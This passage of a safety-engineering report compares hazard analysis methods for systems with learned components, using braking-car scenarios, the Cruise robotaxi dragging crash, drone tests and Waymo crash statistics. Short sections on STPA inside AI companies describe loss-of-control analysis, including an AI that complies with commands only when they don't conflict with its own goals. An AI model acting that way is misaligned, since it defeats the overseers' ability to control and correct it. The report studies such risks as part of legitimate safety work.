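In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or withhold a safe one. Others explain why a safe command might have no effect, as when the brakes lock the wheels on ice. For an unsafe command, the analyst considers four possible causes: the controller has broken down, its decision rules are wrong, another controller has given it a bad instruction, or its model of the world is wrong.

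Here is an invented scenario for the first row of the table:

1. The manufacturer retrains the detector. The new version finds more people at dusk than the old one, and it passes the accuracy test, which counts any mark with a confidence of at least 0.5.
2. The new version gives lower confidences overall. A person in a dark coat at dusk used to get about 0.7 and now gets 0.55. Shadows have dropped further, from 0.45 to 0.2, so the new version is better at telling people from shadows.
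3. The braking software still ignores marks below 0.6, as its specification requires. The engineers chose that limit for the old detector.
4. The radar picks up the person as a weak track. The specification tells the software not to brake for a weak track alone.
5. The software does not command braking, and the car closes on the person.

The detector, radar and software all meet their specifications. An FMEA team that looked only at the detector would probably give it better scores after the retraining. The problem is in the top row of the control structure, where nobody has to check the limit when a new detector is released. One remedy is to require engineers to reset and retest the limit before every release.

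Analysts sometimes reduce a scenario to a list of single factors, such as "low confidence" or "weak radar track". Leveson and Thomas say this turns STPA back into FMEA, because the list no longer shows how the factors combine. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

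### The controller's picture of the world

In STPA, the picture that a controller acts on is called the process model. In ordinary software, it is a set of stored values, such as "person in path: no". In a human controller, it is a mental model.

The crash of the Mars Polar Lander shows how a wrong process model can cause an accident. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, sensors on them produced false touchdown signals. Such noise was normal, but the software requirements didn't mention it. Thomas (2024) traces the accident from the false signal to a process model in which the lander was on the ground, and from there to the command that disabled the thrusters while the lander was still 40 metres up.

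People also make mistakes when feedback is missing. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. Leveson and Thomas explain that the simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Fitting stronger pedals would not have supplied the missing feedback.

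In the dusk scenario, the braking software's process model is "nobody in the path". An engineer can find that value in the car's log and compare it with the video. Although the detector is a neural network, the value the braking software acts on is still readable because engineers wrote the software that stores it.

Suppose the manufacturer instead trains one network to turn camera images directly into brake pressure. The network is now the controller, and no stored value records whether a person is in the path. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) suggest treating a model's internal representation, meaning the patterns it computes between input and output, as its process model. They acknowledge that developers don't control what a model learns and sometimes don't understand it. The analyst can still write "the network responds as if the road were clear", but has to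 test that claim by changing the images and measuring the brake pressure.

Rismani and colleagues also describe the reward as the decision rule of an insulin-dosing system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. This is doubtful for many such systems, because developers often use the reward only to train the network, which then chooses actions without it. An analyst who examines the reward learns what the developers wanted the network to do, which may differ from what it does.

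### Adding developers and data to the diagram

If nobody can read the controller, one option is to analyse the people and steps around it more closely. Rismani and colleagues do this in PHASE, a guideline that adapts STPA for analysts without safety training. They tried STPA on three systems:

| System | Type of model | Who acts on the output | One unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs | A clinician | The data team chooses variables that already reflect clinicians' suspicions of sepsis |
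| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning | An insulin pump, with no human decision | The pump does not release enough insulin |
| Storyboards for videos | A generative model that makes images from text | An artist | The developers set the threshold of a safety filter badly |

The sepsis case is the most instructive, although its model is the simplest. The system should raise an alarm before clinicians suspect sepsis. If its inputs already reflect their suspicion, it could do well in tests but give no useful warning on the ward. The regression would have worked correctly, and the people who prepared the data would have taken the unsafe action.

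The case studies also revealed a missing connection like the one in the dusk scenario. Model developers often use a dataset that another group collected earlier, and the two groups give each other no feedback. Rismani and colleagues also count losses other than injury, such as the loss of a patient's privacy or an artist's creativity.

Their study shows that the steps of STPA fit three very different models, but not how many hazards the steps find, because the researchers did not compare PHASE with any other technique and only four people tested the draft guideline. They also concede that a diagram of commands and feedback describes collaboration poorly. For example, when two teams settle a requirement together, neither obviously belongs above the other in the diagram.

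Qi and colleagues, who built HILLS, the three-level version of HAZOP, extended STPA similarly in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Their method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the stages of a model's lifecycle and also examines the model layer by layer. In the braking car, the lifecycle loops would treat the annotators as controllers and their labels as commands. An analyst would then ask from what feedback the annotators would find out that they have been skipping people at bus stops. Examining the layers is less promising because, as in HILLS, nobody has decided what a given layer should do.

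### Testing a learned policy phase by phase

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analyse a network that is itself the controller. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated drone to carry a package through a forest. The drone's policy, the learned rule that turns sensor readings into actions, is a single network with no separate parts for navigation or avoiding trees. They therefore divided the mission rather than the network, into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

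For each phase, they wrote unsafe control actions in the usual four categories. They then looked for loss scenarios by experiment, changing the conditions and recording what the drone did. In the obstacle-avoidance test, the drone had to fly past a tree to a target on the other side:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
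| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90 per cent of runs. The researchers attributed most of the problems to steering corrections of the wrong size. In the wind, some corrections were too weak and others too strong.

The most useful result came from the easiest test, which had one tree and no wind. The drone succeeded in all 20 runs but came closer to the tree than the required minimum of 0.25 metres. An ordinary evaluation that counted arrivals would have produced a perfect score. Senczyszyn and colleagues noticed the problem because they had listed "violates minimum separation from obstacles" as a hazard at the start.

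It is harder to accept their conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, provided the obstacles resembled those in training. The drone had already failed some runs at that wind speed and had broken the separation rule in still air. Twenty successes are also too few to show that failures are rare, since a drone that fails 14 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 20 runs in a row.

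Dividing the mission also makes the commands vague. The policy outputs only a stream of small adjustments, and the researchers label a stretch of them "avoid obstacle". They suggest that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better term. In response to the tests, they added windy stages to the training and a penalty for flying too close to trees, but they left the results of this retraining for later work.

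### Passing control between AI and people

The ship study by Yildiz and colleagues assigned a single failure probability, about 1 in 21, to the handover from software to a human. STPA can break such a handover into the separate things each side must do. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* for small nuclear plants that an AI system and human operators might one day run together.

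They consider two arrangements. In one, human and machine share control, and in the other, the machine runs the process while a human supervises. Control should pass to the human when certain triggers appear, such as a breached safety margin or a fault in the automation. The researchers list seven general control actions, including watching for triggers, requesting a takeover and taking over. Two of the unsafe versions are:

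- The machine requests a takeover too late, when the process is already in a critical phase that the human should be controlling.
- The human takes over when no trigger has appeared, without fully understanding the current state of the process.

Possible causes include gaps in the AI system's training data, too much or too little trust in the machine, and displays that present the triggers badly. The danger also exists without AI. At the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 2010, operators did not finish switching the control rods from automatic to manual control, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

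Mascherona and colleagues did not analyse a particular plant, so the list gives no times. "Too late" might mean two seconds in one reactor and ten minutes in another. They suggest automated reactor start-up as a first real case.

The same questions reveal a problem in the braking car. Suppose the software leaves braking to the driver whenever the driver presses the pedal, to avoid interfering. A driver at 50 km/h sees a person 30 metres ahead and presses gently, expecting the car to add the rest as usual. The software registers the pedal and withholds its command. The driver and the software are each acting on a wrong model of what the other will do. If the car slows by only 2 metres per second every second, it hits the person at about 31 km/h. Full automatic braking, even with a half-second delay, would have stopped the car about 11 metres short of the person.

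### STPA inside an AI company

Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to the companies that build the most advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic company whose AI agent writes code for internal use. The control structure has a safety team at the top, then a software engineer, then the agent, with the company's code at the bottom. In one unsafe control action, the safety team orders a shutdown only after the agent has produced harmful output, because the approval procedure is slow or the warning reached the team late. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) also expect timing to be a particular difficulty, because an AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. Their paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, includes a table of prompts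 for finding such causes. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and used a language model to suggest loss scenarios, so their findings are possibilities for a company to check against its real controls.

### Without likelihoods, what should a team fix first?

STPA can produce hundreds of scenarios, but it doesn't give their probabilities. A manufacturer that can fund only ten fixes must choose which scenarios to address, and STPA's four steps include no method for doing so. VTT, Finland's technical research centre, treats prioritising the results as an extension to STPA. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because, without operating data, a ranking would look more reliable than it was.

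Leveson and Thomas reply that early estimates of likelihood do harm. They argue that nobody can know how likely a hazard is before the design exists, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software, and they have seen projects dismiss plausible scenarios as extremely unlikely. In one of their examples, the manufacturer of an aircraft battery expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They recommend ranking results by the associated losses, which the analyst can do because every scenario traces back to a loss.

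The battery example is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but it doesn't tell a team what to fix first. Ranking by loss also helps little with the braking car, because four of the six unsafe actions in the table lead to the same hazard and the same death. Tests can help rank them to some extent. The drone's success rates give an engineer good reason to work on strong winds before light ones, though they would still need to know how often strong winds blow.

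### Would another analyst draw the same diagram?

Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods. They see the benefit of STPA as recording the analyst's judgements so that others can check them.

Leveson and Thomas argue that mistakes about who controls whom seldom matter much. An analyst who wrongly draws a command as feedback will skip it in the third step, but should reach the same scenario in the fourth by asking what happens when feedback is missing or late. For example, the sepsis warning is feedback if the clinician may ignore it and a command if the hospital requires the clinician to act on it. In either case, the analyst will ask what happens when the warning is wrong or late.

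This reply covers mislabelled arrows, but not controllers that the analyst leaves out. If the car's diagram stopped at the driver, the analyst would have much less reason to ask who resets the confidence limit after retraining, and could easily miss the dusk scenario. The diagram also doesn't usually show physical relationships, such as how close two parts are, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge. If the camera and radar sit side by side behind the same panel, one splash of mud could block both, but the control structure shows them only as two separate sources of feedback.

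### Would the model really do it?

Naming an unsafe action is not evidence that a model would take it. One entry in the table by Barrett and colleagues describes an AI whose goals differ from what its designers intended and that complies with commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. An analyst can write that entry about any AI system, including one that would never behave that way.

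Defenders of STPA reply that it is a worst-case method. It is meant to identify behaviour that the design must prevent, and a requirement such as "the software must not brake hard on a clear road" is worth having whether or not the current version would violate it. Leveson and Thomas also recommend using the scenarios to define tests.

That answer is enough for the requirement, but a learned component takes more work to check than hand-written code. An engineer can read the braking software and confirm that it ignores detections with confidence below 0.6. The engineer has to run the new detector on dusk images to count how often it gives people a confidence below 0.6. A few hundred images would probably expose the problem in the scenario, because the typical confidence had fallen to 0.55. They would be much less likely to reveal a fault that appears only when the person in the dark coat is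 also pushing a pram.

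## Which techniques find accidents that have several causes?

A pedestrian detector may handle a dark coat, dusk or a pram alone but fail when all three occur together. An accident that needs several conditions at once has multiple initiation. With single initiation, one fault is enough to create the hazard, such as an electrical fault that applies the brakes at full force on a clear road. The dusk scenario in the STPA analysis had multiple initiation, because the car would have braked if any one of the retraining, the outdated confidence limit or the weak radar track had been absent.

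A technique can miss an accident that has several causes because it has nowhere to record a combination of causes, or because it has no step that makes the team look for one.

| Technique | Can it record a combination? | Does the procedure prompt a search for one? |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Only as text within a row | No, each row starts from one failure mode |
| HAZOP | Only as text within a row | No, each row starts from one deviation |
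| Event tree | Yes, one initiating event and several barrier failures | Partly: the barriers' successes and failures all get branches, but the tree has a single start |
| Bayesian network | Yes, with any number of causes | Partly: each table covers every combination of a variable's parents, but only the parents somebody has drawn |
| STPA | Yes, a loss scenario can have any number of causes | Partly: the analyst asks why a command could be unsafe, but does not go through the combinations |

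An FMEA or HAZOP team can write "dark coat, dusk and pram" in the causes column, but neither procedure prompts it to. HAZOP detects risks from interactions between components only to a limited extent, according to VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a German car-industry guide to choosing methods. The guide recommends adding an event tree or a fault tree for those risks.

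The initiating event in an event tree can combine two conditions, such as a pedestrian stepping out while the car is already swerving around a cyclist, but the analyst has to think of that combination first.

A team is more likely to consider combinations of causes when it fills in the tables of a Bayesian network. If a missed pedestrian has three yes-or-no causes, such as coat, dusk and pram, the table has eight rows, and the team must give a probability for each, including the row where all three causes are present. With the noisy-OR shortcut, the team gives one probability per cause and never looks at the combinations.

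### Too many combinations to list

If the braking car has 50 failure modes, they make 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2) and 19,600 triples (50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6). At five minutes each, a team needs about 4 hours for the single failures, 102 hours for the pairs and 1,633 hours (41 working weeks) for the triples.

The order of failures can matter too. A radar that fails before the car starts to brake is more dangerous than one that fails when the car has almost stopped. If the team counts each order separately, it has 2,450 pairs and 117,600 triples.

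Many of the conditions that matter are ordinary ones, such as dusk or the presence of a pram, rather than failures. Adding 20 of them to the 50 failure modes raises the number of possible three-way combinations to 54,740.

In practice, engineers don't try to analyze every combination of failures. *Semi-Automatic FMEA Supporting Complex Systems with Combinations and Sequences of Failures* (Walker, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2009) reports that even a partial analysis of combinations is considered too complex, laborious and costly. Computers can list the combinations, but *Automated multiple failure FMEA* (Price and Taylor, 2002) points out that engineers couldn't read, understand and act on the whole list. Every usable technique therefore has to leave out most combinations.

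### The Cruise robotaxi accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. She survived with severe injuries. The operator, General Motors subsidiary Cruise (2024), published an investigation that includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the report's separate timelines. In this shortened version of the combined timeline, time zero is when the robotaxi hit her.

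| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal. The robotaxi is travelling at about 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has sped up to about 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
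| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest, after dragging her about 6 metres |

The robotaxi tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan accurately until the Nissan hit her. It sped up because a learned model correctly predicted that she would leave its lane in time. The planning software checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would collide with each other.

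After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before contact. To avoid her completely, the car had to command braking by that moment, but its software took about half a second to react. Koopman argues that the car would have had more time if it had slowed down while she was on the crossing, as California's traffic rules require.

The dragging had further causes. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected little of her except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, it was programmed to move to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping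 place.

The car also set off without waiting for advice from remote staff in Arizona. They connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving.

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident, and evidently did not count the map error as a fault. It considered the interactions too complex to identify a single root cause. Koopman argues that the absence of faults shows why analysts also need to consider functional insufficiencies.

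### Which entry would have exposed which link?

Each of the five techniques has a place for at least one link in this accident. These are possible entries:

| Technique | Entry | Link it exposes | What it would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The tracker puts a person in the wrong place | The software mistakes a frontal impact for a side impact | The map error, which looks harmless in its own row |
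| HAZOP | "Early" + "movement after a collision" | The car sets off before remote staff can check | Why the software treats moving as safe |
| Event tree | A person lands in the car's lane | Late braking, the wrong response and late help | The car's acceleration before she landed |
| Bayesian network | A person is low and close to the front of the car | One condition makes her hard to track and her position hard to judge | Any cause that nobody has drawn |
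| STPA | The software commands a pull-over when a person is under the car | The dragging | The collision, which needs its own entry under "brake" |

The map error shows what FMEA misses by taking one failure at a time. By itself, a mislabelled lane edge makes the car pull over when it doesn't need to, and a team would probably give that a low severity. The error became dangerous only because the software had also misjudged the impact and a person was under the car.

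An FMEA team might also have focused on the wrong failure mode. Exponent concluded that the software's error about the person's position contributed to the dragging. Its failure to keep recognising them as a person did not, because after a collision the robotaxi treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. A team could easily have ranked the two the other way round, since failing to recognise a person sounds worse than placing them slightly to one side.

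It is hard to decide where an event tree should start and stop. The tree for the emergency-braking car began with a missed pedestrian and ended each path when the car stopped. In a similar tree for the robotaxi, the initiating event would not have occurred, because the car detected the pedestrian long before the accident. Even with the right initiating event, the tree would have ended when the car stopped, 1.78 seconds after the impact and just before it dragged the pedestrian.

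STPA does best on the dragging because its starting point doesn't depend on how the person got under the car. The analyst takes each command, such as "pull over", and looks for situations in which giving it would be dangerous. One fairly obvious situation is when the car has just hit somebody. The analyst then works out why the software might give the command anyway, and can include the misjudged impact, the map error and the failure to wait for remote staff in one loss scenario.

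An STPA diagram could also include the city officials who had complained about robotaxis blocking traffic. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to such criticism, though the investigation does not confirm this. Still, including those officials would have given an analyst a reason to ask how their complaints were affecting the design.

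### The problem of hindsight

Someone who knows how the accident ended can easily write all of these entries. Even after the accident, some Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". People with that view are unlikely to have chosen it as an initiating event or included it in a Bayesian network beforehand.

Koopman answers that a vehicle throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. That seems right, but thousands of other combinations are foreseeable too. A worksheet long enough to include this one would have included many others, and the team would still have had to choose it for action. The STPA entry is least affected by this problem, because an analyst could write it without imagining the Nissan.

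Engineers can prevent an accident from happening again without removing every cause. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes an update to the collision-detection software of 950 driverless systems. The company says that with the update, the robotaxi would have stayed where it was after hitting the pedestrian. That would have prevented the dragging, but not the collision before it.

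### A text cell, a path, a graph or a loop

The techniques also differ in how they show an error spreading. In an FMEA, the tracker's row might give the effect as "collision software receives the wrong position". To learn what happens next, a reader has to find the rows for the collision software, then those for the software that plans the car's movements. If the teams describe the same error in different words, the reader may lose track of it. A HAZOP worksheet has the same weakness, although its consequences column often follows the error further.

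An event tree is the easiest of the five to read because it shows the whole sequence on one branching path. It is less suited to an error that affects two parts of the system at once, such as a wrong position used by both the collision software and a separate check for people near the car.

A Bayesian network can show both routes, but it handles feedback poorly. STPA draws feedback as a loop. In the robotaxi's case, the software commands the car to pull over, the moving car's wheels slip against the trapped person, the wheel-speed sensors register the slip, and the software stops the car. This loop cut the dragging short. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. An STPA diagram shows that the loop exists, but not that it would take about four seconds to trigger a stop.

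A Bayesian network can't contain a loop because the analyst would have no variable to calculate first. For example, an inattentive driver may leave more of the braking to the car, and a car that often brakes by itself may make the driver less attentive. To calculate the driver's attention, the analyst would first need to know how often the car brakes by itself, which depends on the driver's attention.

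A dynamic Bayesian network represents feedback by dividing time into slices and giving each slice its own copy of the variables. For example, attention in January affects automatic braking in January, which affects attention in February. Every arrow points forwards in time or stays within one month, so no loop forms.

Here is an example with invented figures:

- The car brakes for itself in 30 per cent of months with an attentive driver and 60 per cent of months with an inattentive one.
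- After a month with automatic braking, an attentive driver has a 10 per cent chance of becoming inattentive, and an inattentive driver has a 2 per cent chance of recovering.
- After a month without it, the chances are 2 per cent and 10 per cent respectively.

An attentive driver therefore has a 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 4.4 per cent chance of becoming inattentive in any month. An inattentive driver has a 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 5.2 per cent chance of recovering. A driver who starts attentive has a 32 per cent chance of being inattentive after a year, and this chance eventually levels off at 46 per cent. A network with a single variable for attention would have to use one fixed probability of inattention for the whole period.

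Time slices make the network much larger. The robotaxi accident lasted 16.7 seconds, from the pedestrian's first step onto the crossing to the car's final stop. With ten variables and a slice every tenth of a second, the network would have 1,670 nodes. The analyst could reuse the same probability tables in each slice, but would still have to identify the ten variables.

### Extensions for several failures

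Some researchers have tried to make FMEA cover combinations of failures by using software to select them. Price and Taylor, for example, use approximate component failure rates to pick the most likely combinations. This works best for hardware whose failures are independent. If two failures share a cause, multiplying their rates makes the pair seem much rarer than it is, and the software may discard it. Learned components often have no reliable failure rate to enter.

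*Common cause analysis* starts from the shared condition instead. VDA recommends looking for software modules, libraries and operating-system services that several functions use, and for mistakes in development tools that could affect all those functions. For the braking car, this could reveal that one overloaded processor delays both the detector and the radar software. But VDA warns that a static analysis can miss common causes that arise only when the software runs. Such an analysis could easily miss the case of a person lying close to the bumper, because the shared condition is in the scene, not the design.

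A car could also track dangerous combinations while it drives. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) proposes building models from risk factors, each of which marks some of a machine's possible states as safe and others as dangerous. Engineers must choose the factors themselves, but they can then combine them and specify how they depend on one another. For the robotaxi, one factor might be "the tracker has lost a nearby pedestrian" and another "the car has just hit something". Engineers could then forbid the car to move while both apply.

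The FMEA handbook from AIAG and VDA has its own extension, *FMEA for monitoring and system response* (FMEA-MSR). The team considers what happens when a fault occurs while a customer is using the car, whether the car will detect it, and whether the car's response will reduce the harm. The team rates how often the fault arises in use and how well the car monitors for it, instead of using the usual occurrence and detection scores. Each row can therefore cover one important kind of pair, a fault and a monitor that fails to detect it. For the braking car, a row might combine a dirty camera lens with a blockage sensor that doesn't detect the dirt.

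VDA acknowledges that FMEA-MSR covers only operating states that the team already knows about. The method can also miss harm caused by a safety response, as happened in the robotaxi accident. Cruise designed the pull-over to reduce danger and disruption after a collision, so an FMEA-MSR team would probably have listed it as a response that makes a fault less harmful. But with a person under the car, the pull-over caused further harm. To identify this hazard, the team would have had to analyse the pull-over as a possible source of hazards, with its own rows for pulling over too early or in the wrong circumstances.

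## Can the failure probability of a learned component be estimated?

Engineers can estimate how often a learned component fails, but each estimate holds only for one version of the component in one mix of situations. Testing also cannot confirm very low failure rates, which event trees and Bayesian networks often require. To estimate those rates, engineers have to add assumptions, some of which are hard to check.

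### What a failure rate means for a detector

Engineers can estimate the radar's failure rate by counting breakdowns among many copies of it. This doesn't work for the pedestrian detector, because if 1,000 copies process the same recording, they all miss the same people, and the engineers learn no more than they would from one copy.

The chance element is in which pedestrians the car meets. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore define a classifier's failure probability as the chance that it gets the next random input wrong. For a list of possible inputs, that is:

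λ = Op(x₁) × I(x₁) + Op(x₂) × I(x₂) + …

Op(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and I(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The Op values make up the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the system receives in real use. Training determines which inputs the model gets wrong, but the Op values depend on where and when people drive the car. A miss rate measured in a commuter's car is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate in a taxi with the same detector.

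### How many encounters does a test need?

Suppose engineers want to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and it gets through a whole test without a miss. The necessary length of the test follows in three steps:

1. If the miss rate is p, the chance of n encounters in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The engineers want a detector that bad to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05.
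3. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The top is about −3 and, for small p, the bottom is about −p, so n is about 3/p.

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the test needs 30,000 encounters if there are no misses, about 47,000 if there is one, and about 63,000 if there are two. For the whole car's rate of 2 collisions per million encounters, an invented figure from the first event tree, it needs 1.5 million encounters without a collision.

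The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and follow the operational profile. A thousand encounters on one street on one sunny afternoon provide much less evidence than a thousand independent encounters drawn from that profile. Engineers also need a way to identify misses without relying on the detector. If they use its output to determine when a pedestrian was present, they will record every miss as an empty road.

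For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the kind aircraft makers set for flight controls, the same rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical test could confirm such a rate. They also rejected the usual workaround of running several versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates, because nobody could show that the versions fail independently.

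Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that if a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion of it should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. With human drivers, the United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

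### What can robotaxi mileage support now?

The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but Waymo's headline results don't answer their question because they combine deaths with serious injuries. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, so one or two deaths would be weak evidence of whether Waymo is safer than human drivers.

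Serious crashes are more frequent and therefore more informative. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. These figures imply about 3 crashes against an expected 58. By the 5 per cent standard of the test bound, a count of 3 rules out any true average above about 8. That is far below 58, so there is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

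It is much weaker for individual cities. Waymo shows a 100 per cent reduction in three of them, because its cars had no serious crashes there. The 3/p rule shows how much each of these zeros is worth:

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Human rate per million miles | Highest Waymo rate that zero crashes leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
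| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. This is good evidence that they do better than human drivers in Los Angeles, just enough evidence in Austin, and too little in Atlanta, where human drivers would also have about a 15 per cent chance of no serious crashes over the same distance.

The count of 3 crashes involving serious injury or death could still rise. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms the serious injury or death, and it lists a case as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. An earlier edition of the figures, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, also implies 3 crashes. Either no such crash occurred in the next 100 million miles or some reports are late.

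The comparison comes from Waymo, although it uses crash reports that US law requires and that outsiders can check. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's 95 per cent, but the two figures use different measures. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped beforehand, and Waymo's own human benchmark leaves out motorways.

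The main limitation for hazard analysis is that these rates describe whole cars. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about 93. The detector may hardly ever miss anyone, or other sensors and cautious driving may make up for its misses, so an analyst can't use the 7 crashes to calculate the miss rate that an event tree needs. The company could also collect this record only after it had put the cars on the road.

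### From a hazard to a failure probability

Dong and colleagues try to produce a number before release. They demonstrate their method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines:

1. A HAZOP team combines "wrong value" with the data that pass from the object detector to the route planner. One cause is misclassification, and one consequence is a collision with the equipment.
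2. The analysts write out the chain of events from cause to consequence. The chain becomes one path through a fault tree whose top event is "loss of a safe distance".
3. Somebody decides how probable the top event may be, and the analysts divide that allowance among the components. The classifier's share becomes its target.
4. The engineers estimate the classifier's actual failure probability. If it exceeds the target, they retrain the classifier or improve another component and try again.

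The third step has no figure yet. Dong and colleagues suggest that the vehicle should do at least as well as human divers or people steering a robot remotely, but they found that data on how those people perform are lacking.

For the fourth step, they divide the possible inputs into small cells of nearly identical inputs. The cells are small enough that all the inputs in one should have the same right answer. Within each cell, the engineers try many slightly altered inputs and record the share that the model gets wrong. They then weight each cell by how often real inputs fall in it:

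λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Each Opᵢ is now the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the model's error rate inside that cell. A plain accuracy test checks the model on one image of a pedestrian, while this method also checks it on very similar images. It gives more weight to errors on common kinds of image than on rare ones.

In the simplest example, each input is a pair of numbers, so the inputs form a square, which the researchers divided into 62,500 cells (250 × 250). The average error rate across the cells was 0.30 per cent. Weighting raised it to 0.49 per cent, because most errors lay near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

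Their upper limit for this estimate, at 97.5 per cent confidence, also rounds to 0.49 per cent. That matches their formula only if the figure they list as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88 per cent.

Images have far too many cells to try them all. The underwater vehicle's pictures contain 196,608 numbers each, which the researchers compressed to 8 before estimating the operational profile. They then tested a random sample of cells. They did the same for two public image collections, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to fool it:

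| Images | Training | Errors on test images | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small colour photographs | Ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small colour photographs | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, which model is better depends on the measure, because the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs but many more on slightly altered ones. For the digits, the estimate is about 50 times lower than the ordinary model's test error. An analyst's fault tree would give very different results depending on which of these numbers went into it.

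The vehicle tests show the same trade-off. Adversarial training improved the underwater detector's estimated reliability but reduced its average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.92 to 0.85. On a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers concluded that too large a loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain.

The estimate depends on several assumptions, and three matter most for a pedestrian detector:

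- *The data match real use.* Engineers often collect training images in equal numbers for each category, so that the model learns them all. Such a collection has the wrong Op values until somebody reweights it.
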